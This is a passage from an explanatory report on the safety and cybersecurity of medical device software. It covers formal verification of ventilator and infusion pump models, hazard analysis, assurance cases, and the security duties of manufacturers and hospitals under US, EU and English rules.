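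A manufacturer can add a second program to check the first. If each fails once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million uses. Butler and Finelli found no sufficient basis for assuming independence, even when separate teams write the programs. Two teams can easily misunderstand the same difficult requirement.

Simulation lets testers choose dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. In *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ren and Kouzel (2022) tested two programs that read a patient's blood sugar and set the dose from an insulin pump. They connected the programs to mathematical models of patients and introduced faults based on real recalls and adverse event reports. The simulations produced 25 years of data for 20 patient profiles.

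Even 25 years is only about 219,000 hours, too few to rule out rare failures by the 3/T rule. Simulation let the researchers see how a program responds to a faulty sensor without endangering anyone, but the results depend on the patient models. The two programs kept simulated blood sugar in a safe range 93 and 79 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for patients in a clinical trial. Some of the difference may come from meals, exercise and other parts of daily life that the models only approximate.

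### Proving that a model meets its requirements

A test checks one run of a program. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a simplified model of it, meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows.

Take a ventilator that enters a fail-safe mode after a serious error. In that mode it should close the valve that lets gas in and open the valve that lets gas out, so that the machine does not obstruct a patient who can still breathe. An engineer can write the requirement as:

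mode = Failsafe ⇒ in_valve = Closed ∧ out_valve = Open

The symbol ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". To prove that the requirement always holds, a program called a prover checks two things:

1. The requirement is true when the machine starts.
2. If the requirement is true before an event, such as a button press or an error, it is still true afterwards. The prover checks this for every event in the model.

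Together these show that the requirement holds after any sequence of events, however long. If an engineer wrote an error event that changed the mode but not the valve positions, the proof would fail at that event.

A proof covers only the model of the ventilator. If the real ventilator has a timer that overflows after 91 days and the model omits it, the ventilator will still stop even though the proof is correct.

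### The ABZ 2024 ventilator

*The Mechanical Lung Ventilator Case Study* (Bonfanti and Gargantini, 2024) gave researchers a ventilator to model for the 2024 meeting of ABZ, a conference on formal (mathematical) methods for designing software. It is based on the Mechanical Ventilator Milano, which an international team developed during the COVID-19 pandemic and the FDA authorised for emergency use. That team used no formal methods, mainly because its developers did not know any.

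Bonfanti and Gargantini count around 370 requirements in the specification, while *Adventures in FRET and Specification* reports 319. They simplified the original machine in two ways that matter for safety. They removed the supervisor, which monitored the rest of the ventilator and raised alarms that other parts had missed, and they left out audible alarms. A proof based on the specification therefore cannot show that a nurse in the corridor would hear an alarm if a patient stopped breathing. Bonfanti and Gargantini also warn against using the document as the specification for a real ventilator.

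In *FRETting and Formal Modelling*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2024) translated 142 of the requirements into a restricted form of English that a NASA tool converts into logic. They then built a model of the controller that covers about 30 of those requirements. Their software generated 79 statements to prove and proved them all automatically. The results included the rule about valve positions in fail-safe mode and the same rule for when ventilation is off.

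Farrell and colleagues' model omitted much of the ventilator, including the alarm requirements and most of the screen, which they left for later work. Their modelling language has no built-in way to represent time, so they assumed a correct clock. They took the order in which the controller moves between modes directly from a diagram in the specification, so any error in the diagram would also be in the model. They could not formalise the rule that the ventilator is for patients over 40 kilograms, because the specification gives the machine no way to check a patient's weight.

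Translating the requirements exposed problems before anyone had proved anything. One requirement implied that a prolonged inflation to reopen the lungs starts when the user presses a button, while another had it start at the end of a breath in. A third barred the ventilator from operating after a failed self-test but did not say when the bar ended, so a programmer who followed it literally could have left the machine stuck. Farrell and colleagues had no ventilator expert to consult about such gaps. Bonfanti and Gargantini report that another team's work led them to correct the specification.

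Other researchers have covered more of the machine. *An Event-B Model of a Mechanical Lung Ventilator* (2024) includes the controller and some of the alarms. *Developing a Prototype of a Mechanical Ventilator Controller from Requirements to Code* (2021) starts with a simple model of the Milano ventilator and adds detail in stages, with a proof that each stage is consistent with the one before. A tool then generated the prototype's program from the final model, which removes the chance of a programmer misreading the model.

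Lack of skills may be less of an obstacle than it was for the Milano team. In *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture*, a newcomer to formal methods moved more than 90 per cent of an existing model of an epilepsy implant into a tool that uses structured English. But translating a finished model is easier than creating one.

### The generic infusion pump

Researchers at the FDA and the University of Pennsylvania tried a similar approach on a pain-relief pump that lets patients press a button for an extra dose. They worked from a generic design and 97 safety requirements that the FDA had helped to publish. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2011) describes the model they built, which had more than 50 states and 100 transitions between them. The researchers then used a model checker, a program that checks whether a model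 can reach a state that breaks a rule.

They proved 20 of the 97 requirements, about a fifth. The table shows what happened to the rest.

| Result | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved on the model | 20 | The pump gives no extra dose during its start-up self-test |
| Precise enough to prove, but the model lacked the detail | 23 | The pump recalculates the remaining drug before each extra dose |
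| Possible to check only on the finished pump | 31 | Each log entry has a date and time |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions in flow at low rates "should be minimal" |

Some proofs covered less than the wording of the original requirements suggests. One requirement was that the pump sound an alarm when the drug reservoir falls to a set level. The model did not include the part of the software that calculates the level, so the team proved only that the alarm sounds after that part reports a low reservoir. If the calculation is wrong, the reservoir can run dry without an alarm even though the proof is valid. Another requirement was that patients get no extra doses while the pump is alarming. Kim and colleagues' published formula for this includes only the alarm for an unknown drug, so it would not cover the pump's other alarms unless they checked those separately.

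A tool turned the model into code, but the team had to write the code connecting it to the motor, buttons and clock by hand. They tested the handwritten code on a real pump instead of proving it correct. They thought the most error-prone step was separating the pump's code from its surroundings.

Later work on the same pump suggests that requirements need checking as much as programs do. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) examined whether any program could meet all the requirements for each of the pump controller's six parts. Five parts passed, but the requirements for the part that manages the infusion contained a subtle error that meant no program could meet them all.

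A manufacturer that uses these results still has to verify its own products. The University of Pennsylvania says so on its page *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*, and does not claim that the material is complete or correct.

### Looking for unsafe commands

A proof can only show that a device meets the requirements engineers have listed, so they also need to look for requirements they have missed. One way to find missing requirements is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped develop after studying accidents like those of the Therac-25. It treats an accident as a failure of control. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) explains that analysts draw the system as layers, each of which limits the one below and receives information back from it. On a ventilator, a nurse controls the program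 through the settings, and the program controls the patient's breathing through the valves.

The analyst takes each command and asks how it could be dangerous. For the command "start a breath", the answers might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The program does not give it | A sedated patient gets no air |
| The program gives it while the outlet is blocked | Pressure builds up in the lungs |
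| The program gives it too early | The patient has not finished breathing out, so air accumulates |
| The breath lasts too long | The lungs overinflate |

The next step is to work out why the program might do this. Suppose it starts each breath on a timer. A patient with severe asthma may need four seconds to breathe out, while the timer allows two. Each new breath adds to the air still in the lungs, and the pressure in the chest can rise until it interferes with the heart. This can happen even when every sensor and valve is working and the program is doing what its designers specified.

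Older methods can miss hazards that arise when no part has failed. In failure mode and effects analysis, for instance, engineers go through the parts of a device and work out what happens if each one fails.

The analyst then writes a requirement to prevent the danger. Requiring the program to wait until the patient has finished breathing out would stop air from accumulating, but it could leave the patient with too few breaths, the first danger in the table. It may be better for the program to warn the nurse when the next breath is due and air is still leaving the lungs, so that the nurse can decide whether to lower the rate. The analyst also has to check that the screen shows enough information for that decision.

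STPA produces requirements, but somebody still has to test or prove that the finished program meets them. It does not estimate how likely an unsafe command is. The results also depend on who does the analysis, since a team with no clinician might never think of the patient with asthma.

### A small assurance case

A manufacturer's test results, proofs and hazard analyses may be spread across hundreds of documents. An assurance case connects them in one argument, so that a reviewer can see which evidence supports which conclusion. The following invented example concerns a ventilator that stops.

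| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the ventilator stops delivering breaths, an alarm sounds within 10 seconds |
| Argument | A separate circuit with its own battery monitors airway pressure. It sounds the alarm if it detects no breath for 8 seconds, even if the main program has crashed |
| Evidence | Engineers halted the main program 500 times, and the alarm sounded within 10 seconds every time. An independent reviewer confirmed that the circuit shares no parts with the main computer |
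| Doubt | Water moving in the tube might cause pressure changes that the circuit mistakes for breaths. All 500 tests used a dry tube |

The case looks convincing only if the last row is left out. By the same arithmetic as before, 500 successes put the chance of a missed alarm below 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But that limit applies only to dry tubes, and tubes in hospitals are often wet because ventilators humidify the air. The manufacturer could repeat the tests with water in the tube, add a flow sensor to the circuit, or narrow the claim to dry tubes, which would make it true but almost useless to a hospital.

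A full case has many such claims. Published cases for the generic pump, for example, must address both overdose and underdose, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024).

### The FDA's request for infusion pumps

The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends that manufacturers organise their applications for clearance as a safety assurance case. The FDA first proposed asking for these cases in April 2010, after years of pump recalls, and issued its final guidance in December 2014. Like other FDA guidance, this is advice, so a company can propose another approach.

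According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2014), manufacturers had reported the cause of some pump problems as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of these to design faults that the manufacturers could have corrected during development. A company that has to connect each hazard to a protection, and each protection to a test, is more likely to notice when one is missing.

The guidance covers new and modified pumps. RAPS reported that a modified pump needs an assurance case if it does not already have one. The FDA defines the pump "system" to include the tubing, the network, the patient, the surroundings and the user, so a manufacturer cannot limit its argument to the software. The case should also address problems such as a screen that a nurse can easily misread.

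### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Critics, including Leveson, object that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The manufacturer starts by claiming that its device is safe and then collects support for that claim. In the invented example, an engineer who wants to finish the case can easily add another 500 tests with a dry tube and may not think of water. AECL's engineers had plenty of arguments that the Therac-25 could not overdose anyone.

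A well-organised assurance case can persuade a reviewer even when parts of it are missing, because missing parts are harder to see than weak ones. Minor errors can also survive publication. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* renumbers parts of a published case for the generic pump because several had the same identifier. The duplicates did no harm in a research paper, but in a case for a real pump they could lead a reviewer to the wrong evidence. The paper studies the use of language models to fill in templates for assurance cases. This may save a great deal of writing, but it could also make a case that looks complete easier to produce than the evidence it needs.

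Several remedies involve looking for reasons the device might be unsafe. In eliminative argumentation, the author lists doubts about each claim in the assurance case and tries to remove them one by one. Any that remain stay visible to the reviewer. A company can also assign a separate team to argue that the device is dangerous, ideally people who do not depend on the project's success. Hazard analyses such as STPA help because they start with what could go wrong. All of these methods still rely on someone thinking of the particular hazard, such as the water in the tube.

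There is little direct evidence about whether assurance cases make devices safer. Comparing pump recalls before and after 2014 would not settle the question, because the FDA was also watching pumps more closely and manufacturers were adding network connections. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could hide known flaws in the documents for an invented pump, give one group of reviewers an assurance case and another the same evidence in the usual format, and count how many flaws each group found. Until there are good results of this kind, the strongest reason to ask for an assurance case is that it lets outsiders see and challenge the manufacturer's reasoning, though this only helps if someone qualified reads it critically.

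### When the software changes

Security updates replace the software version that the tests, proofs and assurance case describe. If a manufacturer updates 1,000 ventilators every 90 days, the ventilators run for at most 2.16 million hours on each version. Showing a rate below one failure per million hours takes 3 million hours, so the manufacturer can't show it unless some of the evidence from earlier versions still applies.

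Frequent updates can hide a fault like Hamilton's, which appears after a ventilator has run for 91 days without a restart. If each update restarts the machine, the fault stays hidden until a hospital skips an update.

After a small change to a device, the manufacturer has to work out which of the old evidence is affected, often by hand. Discarding all of it every time would make security updates impossibly slow, while keeping all of it would repeat the mistake of assuming that a small change has small effects. Zeller, Ratiu and Höfig (2021), in *Towards the Adoption of Model-based Engineering for the Development of Safety-critical Systems*, describe practice at Siemens, where they worked. Engineers on medical devices maintained tables of failure analyses by hand and reused them by copying and pasting. After each design change, somebody had to review every table and diagram in full. Zeller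 and colleagues propose linking each analysis to the component it concerns, so that engineers can see which parts need attention when a component changes. They do not measure how much time this would save.

Handwritten copies of requirements also fall out of date. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) describes two sets of properties for the generic pump, one maintained by hand and the other generated automatically from the requirements. The handwritten set lagged behind when the requirements changed, and the two sets gave different verification results. A manufacturer using outdated properties could prove that its software meets requirements that have since changed.

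A pump with ten optional features has 1,024 possible combinations to check. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) applies a method that checks a model of all the combinations together and puts the result into the assurance case. If the model changes, the manufacturer can rerun the analysis in less time than it would take to repeat tests on physical pumps.

Suppose a security update replaces the encryption component in the hypothetical ventilator. The separate alarm circuit does not use encryption, so its tests still apply as long as the update cannot alter the circuit. Encryption uses processor time, so the manufacturer has to check again that the main program controls each breath on schedule. If the ventilator also sends alarms to a central screen, the manufacturer has to repeat the tests of that function too, because the new component handles the messages.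 The more completely a designer separates treatment from communication, the more of the evidence remains valid after a security update.

An attacker may sometimes be able to exploit a weakness before the manufacturer can finish testing the update that fixes it. The manufacturer can then repeat only the most important tests and install the update on a limited number of devices first. A thousand ventilators running for a week without a failure provide 168,000 hours of operation, enough to put the failure rate below about one in 56,000 hours. This limited release would probably reveal a common fault before the update reached every hospital, but not a rare fault or one that takes months to appear. Devices still waiting for the update remain vulnerable.

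## What hospitals must do

US law requires manufacturers to offer security updates for new devices, but an update has no effect until a hospital installs it. The hospital's responsibility begins when it chooses a device and lasts until it disposes of the device.

### From purchase to retirement

| Step | What the hospital does | What it needs from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Writes security and support terms into the contract | A software bill of materials (SBOM) and a date until which updates will continue |
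| List | Records each device's model, software version, location and network address | Version numbers that staff can read on the device |
| Assess | Works out what could go wrong on its own network | Known weaknesses, and how the device behaves when the network fails |
| Restrict | Blocks connections the device does not need | A list of the connections it does need |
| Update | Installs approved updates and checks each device afterwards | Tested updates, with instructions for undoing them |
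| Watch | Compares recalls and security notices with its inventory | Prompt notices that name the affected models and versions |
| Practise | Rehearses working without computer systems | Instructions for using the device without a network |
| Retire | Replaces the device and erases its data and passwords | Several years' notice that support will end |

A hospital has the most influence over a manufacturer before it signs the contract. For example, US law does not entitle a hospital to an SBOM, but the hospital can refuse to buy a device without one. The length of support also matters. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* found that vulnerabilities became public on average 3.2 years after purchase, so a two-year support agreement would often expire before they were known.

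A contract can also affect what security information a hospital can look up for itself later. On 19 November, Philips (2026) announced that it was monitoring five critical vulnerabilities in NGINX, a widely used web server program, and knew of no affected products. Customers whose contracts include access to its online portal can look up information on each product there, while others have to ask support staff.

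Every later step depends on the inventory. A hospital that quickly updates 95 per cent of its 3,000 infusion pumps still has to find the other 150.

The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends updating medical devices during routine maintenance, using patches released by the manufacturer. If technicians service a ventilator once a year and updates come out at random times, each update waits six months on average, so urgent updates need a separate visit. Hospitals have reason to wait for the manufacturer's approval. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* warns that an update can stop a medical device working, and *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue* describes a case in which a security patch disrupted a hospital's work.

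### Separating devices on the network

Hospitals can divide a network into sections and control the traffic between them, a practice called segmentation. An intruder who gets into one section, such as the office computers, then cannot automatically reach the ventilators in another.

A ventilator might need only two connections, one to the server that relays its alarms and one to the patient record gateway. The hospital can allow those two and block everything else, provided the manufacturer has documented them. If the documentation omits one, the hospital may discover this when an alarm fails to reach the nurses' station. Technicians should therefore trigger a test alarm after every change to the network.

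Even on a segmented network, an intruder who controls the alarm server can use the permitted connection, so the hospital also has to keep that server up to date.

### Practising for an outage

A downtime procedure sets out how a hospital works manually when its computer systems fail. On a ward with infusion pumps, it would cover printed drug charts, programming pumps by hand, and who carries blood results from the laboratory. Outages can last for weeks and probably cost lives, so written instructions that nobody has tried are poor protection. Geller (2026), in *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges*, reports a recommendation that doctors and nurses train for cyberattacks, even if they expect them to be rare, as firefighters train for major fires.

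Hospitals need to repeat drills because staff change. If a fifth of a ward's nurses are replaced each year and the hospital holds a drill every two years, about 36 per cent of the nurses will never have taken part in one by the next drill. A useful drill also measures something, such as how long an urgent blood result takes to reach the bedside when staff are using paper. The pump's manufacturer has to tell the hospital whether the drug library still works without the network and how many days of records the pump can store.

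### IEC 80001-1 and DCB0160

The international standard IEC 80001-1 (first published in 2010, current edition 2021) covers managing the risks of networks that include medical devices. The manufacturer cannot manage these risks alone, because it does not know what else the hospital will connect. Under the standard, the hospital assesses risks before, during and after it connects a device, and agrees with its suppliers who is responsible for what.

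Under the standard, hospitals should protect safety, effectiveness and security, which can conflict. A new firewall might improve security but delay ventilator alarms, making the ward less safe. The hospital would have to consider this before installing the firewall, test the alarms with it in place, and keep checking them as network traffic grows.

DCB0160 is the hospital's counterpart to DCB0129, the English standard for manufacturers of health IT systems. Before using a system, the hospital must prepare its own hazard log and safety case, with a registered clinician in charge.

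A manufacturer of software that shows ventilator alarms on a central screen might assume in its safety case that someone is always watching it. Only the hospital would know if nobody was at the screen from 2 to 3 in the morning. Under DCB0160, the hospital would record this as a hazard and either have someone watch the screen during that hour or send the alarms to a nurse's pager.

### Which duties are binding

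In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to protect electronic health information. They must analyse the risks, back up data and plan for emergencies. Some measures, including regular tests of the emergency plan, are "addressable", which means a hospital can replace or omit them if it documents why they would not be reasonable.

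In January 2025, HHS proposed making all these measures mandatory. Hospitals would also have to keep an inventory and a network map, scan for vulnerabilities every six months and commission a penetration test every year (Higgins and Hafkey, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but now projects July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicts that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones. The new date is only a planning estimate, and the existing rule applies in the meantime (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026).

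The Security Rule covers patient information rather than treatment, so a hospital could comply with it and still not know whether an intruder could change the settings of a ventilator that stores no patient data.

The European Union's NIS2 directive aims more broadly to keep essential services running. It generally covers healthcare providers with 50 or more staff. They must manage the security risks to their systems, including those from suppliers, and prepare to keep working during an attack. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be held liable for failures.

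NIS2 applies to hospitals through each country's own law. Governments had until 17 October 2024 to pass these laws, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they had not fully done so. A hospital therefore has to check its national law for its exact duties.

The FDA also commissioned a paper on older devices, MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), which creates no legal duties.

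| Document | Status for hospitals |
|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule, existing version | Law in the US |
| HIPAA Security Rule, proposed changes | Not in force; final action projected for July 2027 |
| NIS2 | Binding through national laws in the EU |
| DCB0160 | NHS bodies in England must "have regard to" it |
| IEC 80001-1 | Voluntary standard |
| MITRE's paper on legacy devices | Advice |

### A ventilator with a known weakness and no update

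Suppose a hospital has 20 ventilators with a weakness that would let someone on the hospital's network change their settings. The manufacturer has no update, and new ventilators will take six months to arrive. The hospital can keep the machines connected, isolate them or stop using them. All the numbers below are invented.

An attack would seriously harm two patients. If the chance of an attack in the six months is 10 per cent, the expected number of patients harmed by keeping the ventilators connected is 0.2. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected number is 0.02.

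Disconnecting the ventilators prevents an attack over the network, but nurses elsewhere on the ward no longer get the alarms. Suppose there are 200 urgent alarms in six months, and staff respond too late to 1 in 1,000 with remote alarms and 1 in 200 without them. If half of the late responses cause serious harm, disconnection leads to 0.8 more late responses and 0.4 more patients seriously harmed. An extra nurse on every shift might reduce late responses to 1 in 500, which would lower the added harm to 0.1 patients. But filling one post day and night takes about five nurses, and the hospital may not have them.

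Withdrawing the ventilators removes the weakness but creates a shortage. If ten patients have to move to another hospital because no ventilator is free, and each transfer has a 1 in 20 chance of causing serious harm, the expected number of patients seriously harmed is 0.5.

The hospital could also use partial isolation, blocking every connection except the one that carries alarms. If this prevents nine attacks in ten, the hospital keeps the alarms and most of the protection of full isolation.

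| Option | Expected harm if the chance of attack is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep connected | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Allow only the alarm connection | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Disconnect completely | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Disconnect and add a nurse | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Withdraw, with too few replacements | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nobody knows the chance of an attack, so the hospital should choose an option that works well across a wide range of probabilities. Allowing only the alarm connection is the best option whether the chance is 1 or 10 per cent. It would be a poor choice if the weakness were in the alarm connection, or if the manufacturer could not say which connection carried the alarms.

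The best choice depends on the circumstances. If the hospital has 20 suitable replacements in a storeroom and staff know how to use them, it should withdraw the affected machines. Disconnecting the ventilators from the network does little harm in an intensive care unit with a nurse at every bed, because remote alarms matter less there. During an attack on the hospital's network, staff should disconnect the ventilators from it at once and watch the patients directly.

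### How long updates take

People who write about hospital security often repeat that critical updates for hospital equipment take an average of 491 days. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract* (Hodson, 2026), an announcement, gives this as the current average and cites an essay on AI and software security in a footnote. That essay, *Operation Patchlight* (Brundage, August 2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives the figure without explaining how it was measured.

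The essay's links lead to slides from a June 2024 briefing by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funding agency, for researchers who might apply for money. If the slides are the source, the "current" average was two years old when Siemens repeated it. Neither the essay nor the announcement gives the number of hospitals, the kinds of equipment or the day the count begins.

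These details would affect what a hospital should do. A hospital averages 491 days if it updates half its devices in 30 days and the rest in 952, or if every device takes 491 days. It needs to find its neglected devices in the first case and speed up its whole process in the second. ARPA-H, describing *UPGRADE*, its research programme on the problem, claims more cautiously that health technology "can take over a year to patch at scale". Until someone publishes the data behind the 491 days, hospitals should not use it as a benchmark.

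*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on why updates are late, though it gives no average delay. It draws on meeting records from October 2016 to May 2021 and observations of meetings to study 132 delayed tasks at an Australian state health agency and the company that patched its 1,500 servers. Poor coordination was the most common cause, and most delays occurred during installation.

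One upgrade in the records was meant to take a week but took 11 months. Ten weeks after someone raised the task, a team still had to approve the price. Six weeks later, the agency had not confirmed the approval, and the company still had to supply a list of the servers involved. None of these steps was technically difficult. The study covered servers, not medical devices. It also included only tasks that were already late, so it cannot show how many updates arrived on time.

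An available update may also reach few patients at first. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study of the St. Jude pacemaker updates in which 25 per cent of patients received the new software at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. Some of the others may have declined it, so delay may not explain all of the remaining cases.

### How common legacy devices are

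A legacy device is one still in clinical use that cannot reasonably be protected against current security threats. Hospitals end up with them through ordinary purchasing. If a hospital keeps each ventilator for 15 years, gets updates for only the first 10, and replaces the same number every year, a third of its ventilators will be out of support at any time.

Researchers have measured related problems more often than legacy devices. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), Yaben, Elzer and colleagues searched the internet for services that exchange medical images. After removing decoys that security researchers had set up, they found 3,979 exposed services. Of these, 1,782 (45 per cent) ran outdated or discontinued software. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months.

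The team confirmed only a few as belonging to hospitals. Services that anyone can reach from the internet are also likely to be worse maintained than those behind a firewall, so 45 per cent is probably too high for hospital imaging systems in general.

*Epidemic?* (2021) found vulnerabilities in the online services of 36 per cent of German hospitals, some in software that had been unsupported for years. It did not examine bedside equipment. In 2024 the security company Claroty reported that 14 per cent of the medical devices it studied ran an unsupported operating system, according to Healthcare Brew's *How healthcare IT pros plan for exploits and unpatched devices* (2024). This is the closest figure to a count of legacy devices, but Claroty sells protection for such devices, and its sample may not be typical. The figure would also miss a pump whose operating system is supported but whose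 manufacturer no longer updates the rest of its software.

Legacy devices are therefore common enough that most large hospitals should expect to have some, but the evidence does not support a precise percentage.

### ARPA-H UPGRADE

In May 2024 ARPA-H announced UPGRADE, a programme of more than $50 million to help hospitals find and fix vulnerabilities in days. Its manager, Andrew Carney, told Healthcare Dive that a large company can standardise on a few operating systems, but a hospital has equipment from many manufacturers and can rarely switch any of it off.

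The programme has four parts: a platform that helps hospitals decide what to repair, "digital twins" of their equipment, automatic detection of vulnerabilities, and automatic development of defences. A digital twin is a software copy of a device that lets staff try an update before they install it on the real one. If the copy of a ventilator stopped sending alarms after an update, the hospital would know not to install that update yet. Tests on an incomplete or inaccurate copy can miss faults. For example, a twin that left out the ventilator's data port would have missed the bellavista fault.

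ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten teams and an initial commitment of up to $43 million. Siemens Healthineers leads a team that has a first-phase budget of $6.9 million to simulate when each update would least disrupt patient care. Northeastern University's team is building digital twins for a whole hospital system. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers*, the second phase depends on measured performance in the first, and manufacturers' permission is integral to copying their devices.

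So far, ARPA-H has described the teams' aims but reported no reduction in the time hospitals take to install updates. Galois, which leads another team, has held a hackathon for its project, but this does not show that hospitals can install updates faster.

In August 2025, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a separate contest that ARPA-H helped to fund, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, they found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

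These systems worked on open-source code, which anyone can read and change. A ventilator's manufacturer owns most of its software and would still have to test how any repair affects treatment. The contest also left out installation, where most of the Australian delays occurred. Faster repairs will help hospitals much less if it then takes months for someone to approve the price of each one.

### Who should pay, and who should act

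Some evidence suggests that hospitals neglect security. Yaben and colleagues found 3,979 services, all of which accepted connections without checking who was connecting. An owner can usually put such a service behind a firewall without altering the medical device, but when the researchers notified those responsible, the improvement was modest and short-lived. In Germany, hospitals legally designated as critical infrastructure had more known vulnerabilities than hospitals in general, although the researchers had expected fewer. One possible reason is that designated hospitals are larger and run more services.

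Hospitals reply that they lack the money, staff and permission to do better. In *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, Geller (2026) reports that experts blame the crisis on regulatory failures, tight funding and industry consolidation. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) adds that patients often hold hospitals responsible for the security of devices that the hospitals know little about. Many older devices also cannot check whether an update is genuine. A hospital that changes a ventilator's software itself may lose the manufacturer's support and become responsible for any injury that follows.

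Hospitals deliberately accept some security practices that a bank would consider careless, because a delay in care can kill a patient. In *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026), Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium says that hospitals leave ward computers logged in for a whole shift so that nobody is locked out of a record in an emergency. Many also let clinicians open a restricted record first and justify it afterwards.

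Hospitals depend on manufacturers to repair the software, but they can keep an inventory, separate their networks and hold drills without a manufacturer's permission. A hospital that has done none of these cannot blame its suppliers, though a small hospital may have only one or two people to do all three.

Manufacturers and hospitals should divide the costs in the same way. Manufacturers should pay to develop security updates for as long as they promise support, and should state that period before the sale so that hospitals can compare prices fairly. A $30,000 ventilator with ten years of support costs less per supported year than a $20,000 one with five. Hospitals should budget for installing updates and for replacing the device when support ends.

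Hospitals still have devices they bought before anyone offered such terms. Requiring manufacturers to support them indefinitely would be expensive and sometimes impossible, since the suppliers of their components may have closed. Requiring hospitals to replace them all at once would take working ventilators from patients. Public money is easiest to justify for these older devices, especially in small hospitals that have no spare machines and whose patients would have to travel far to another hospital. Carney wants UPGRADE to work in such hospitals first because he expects that extending a system from small hospitals to large ones will be easier than the reverse.
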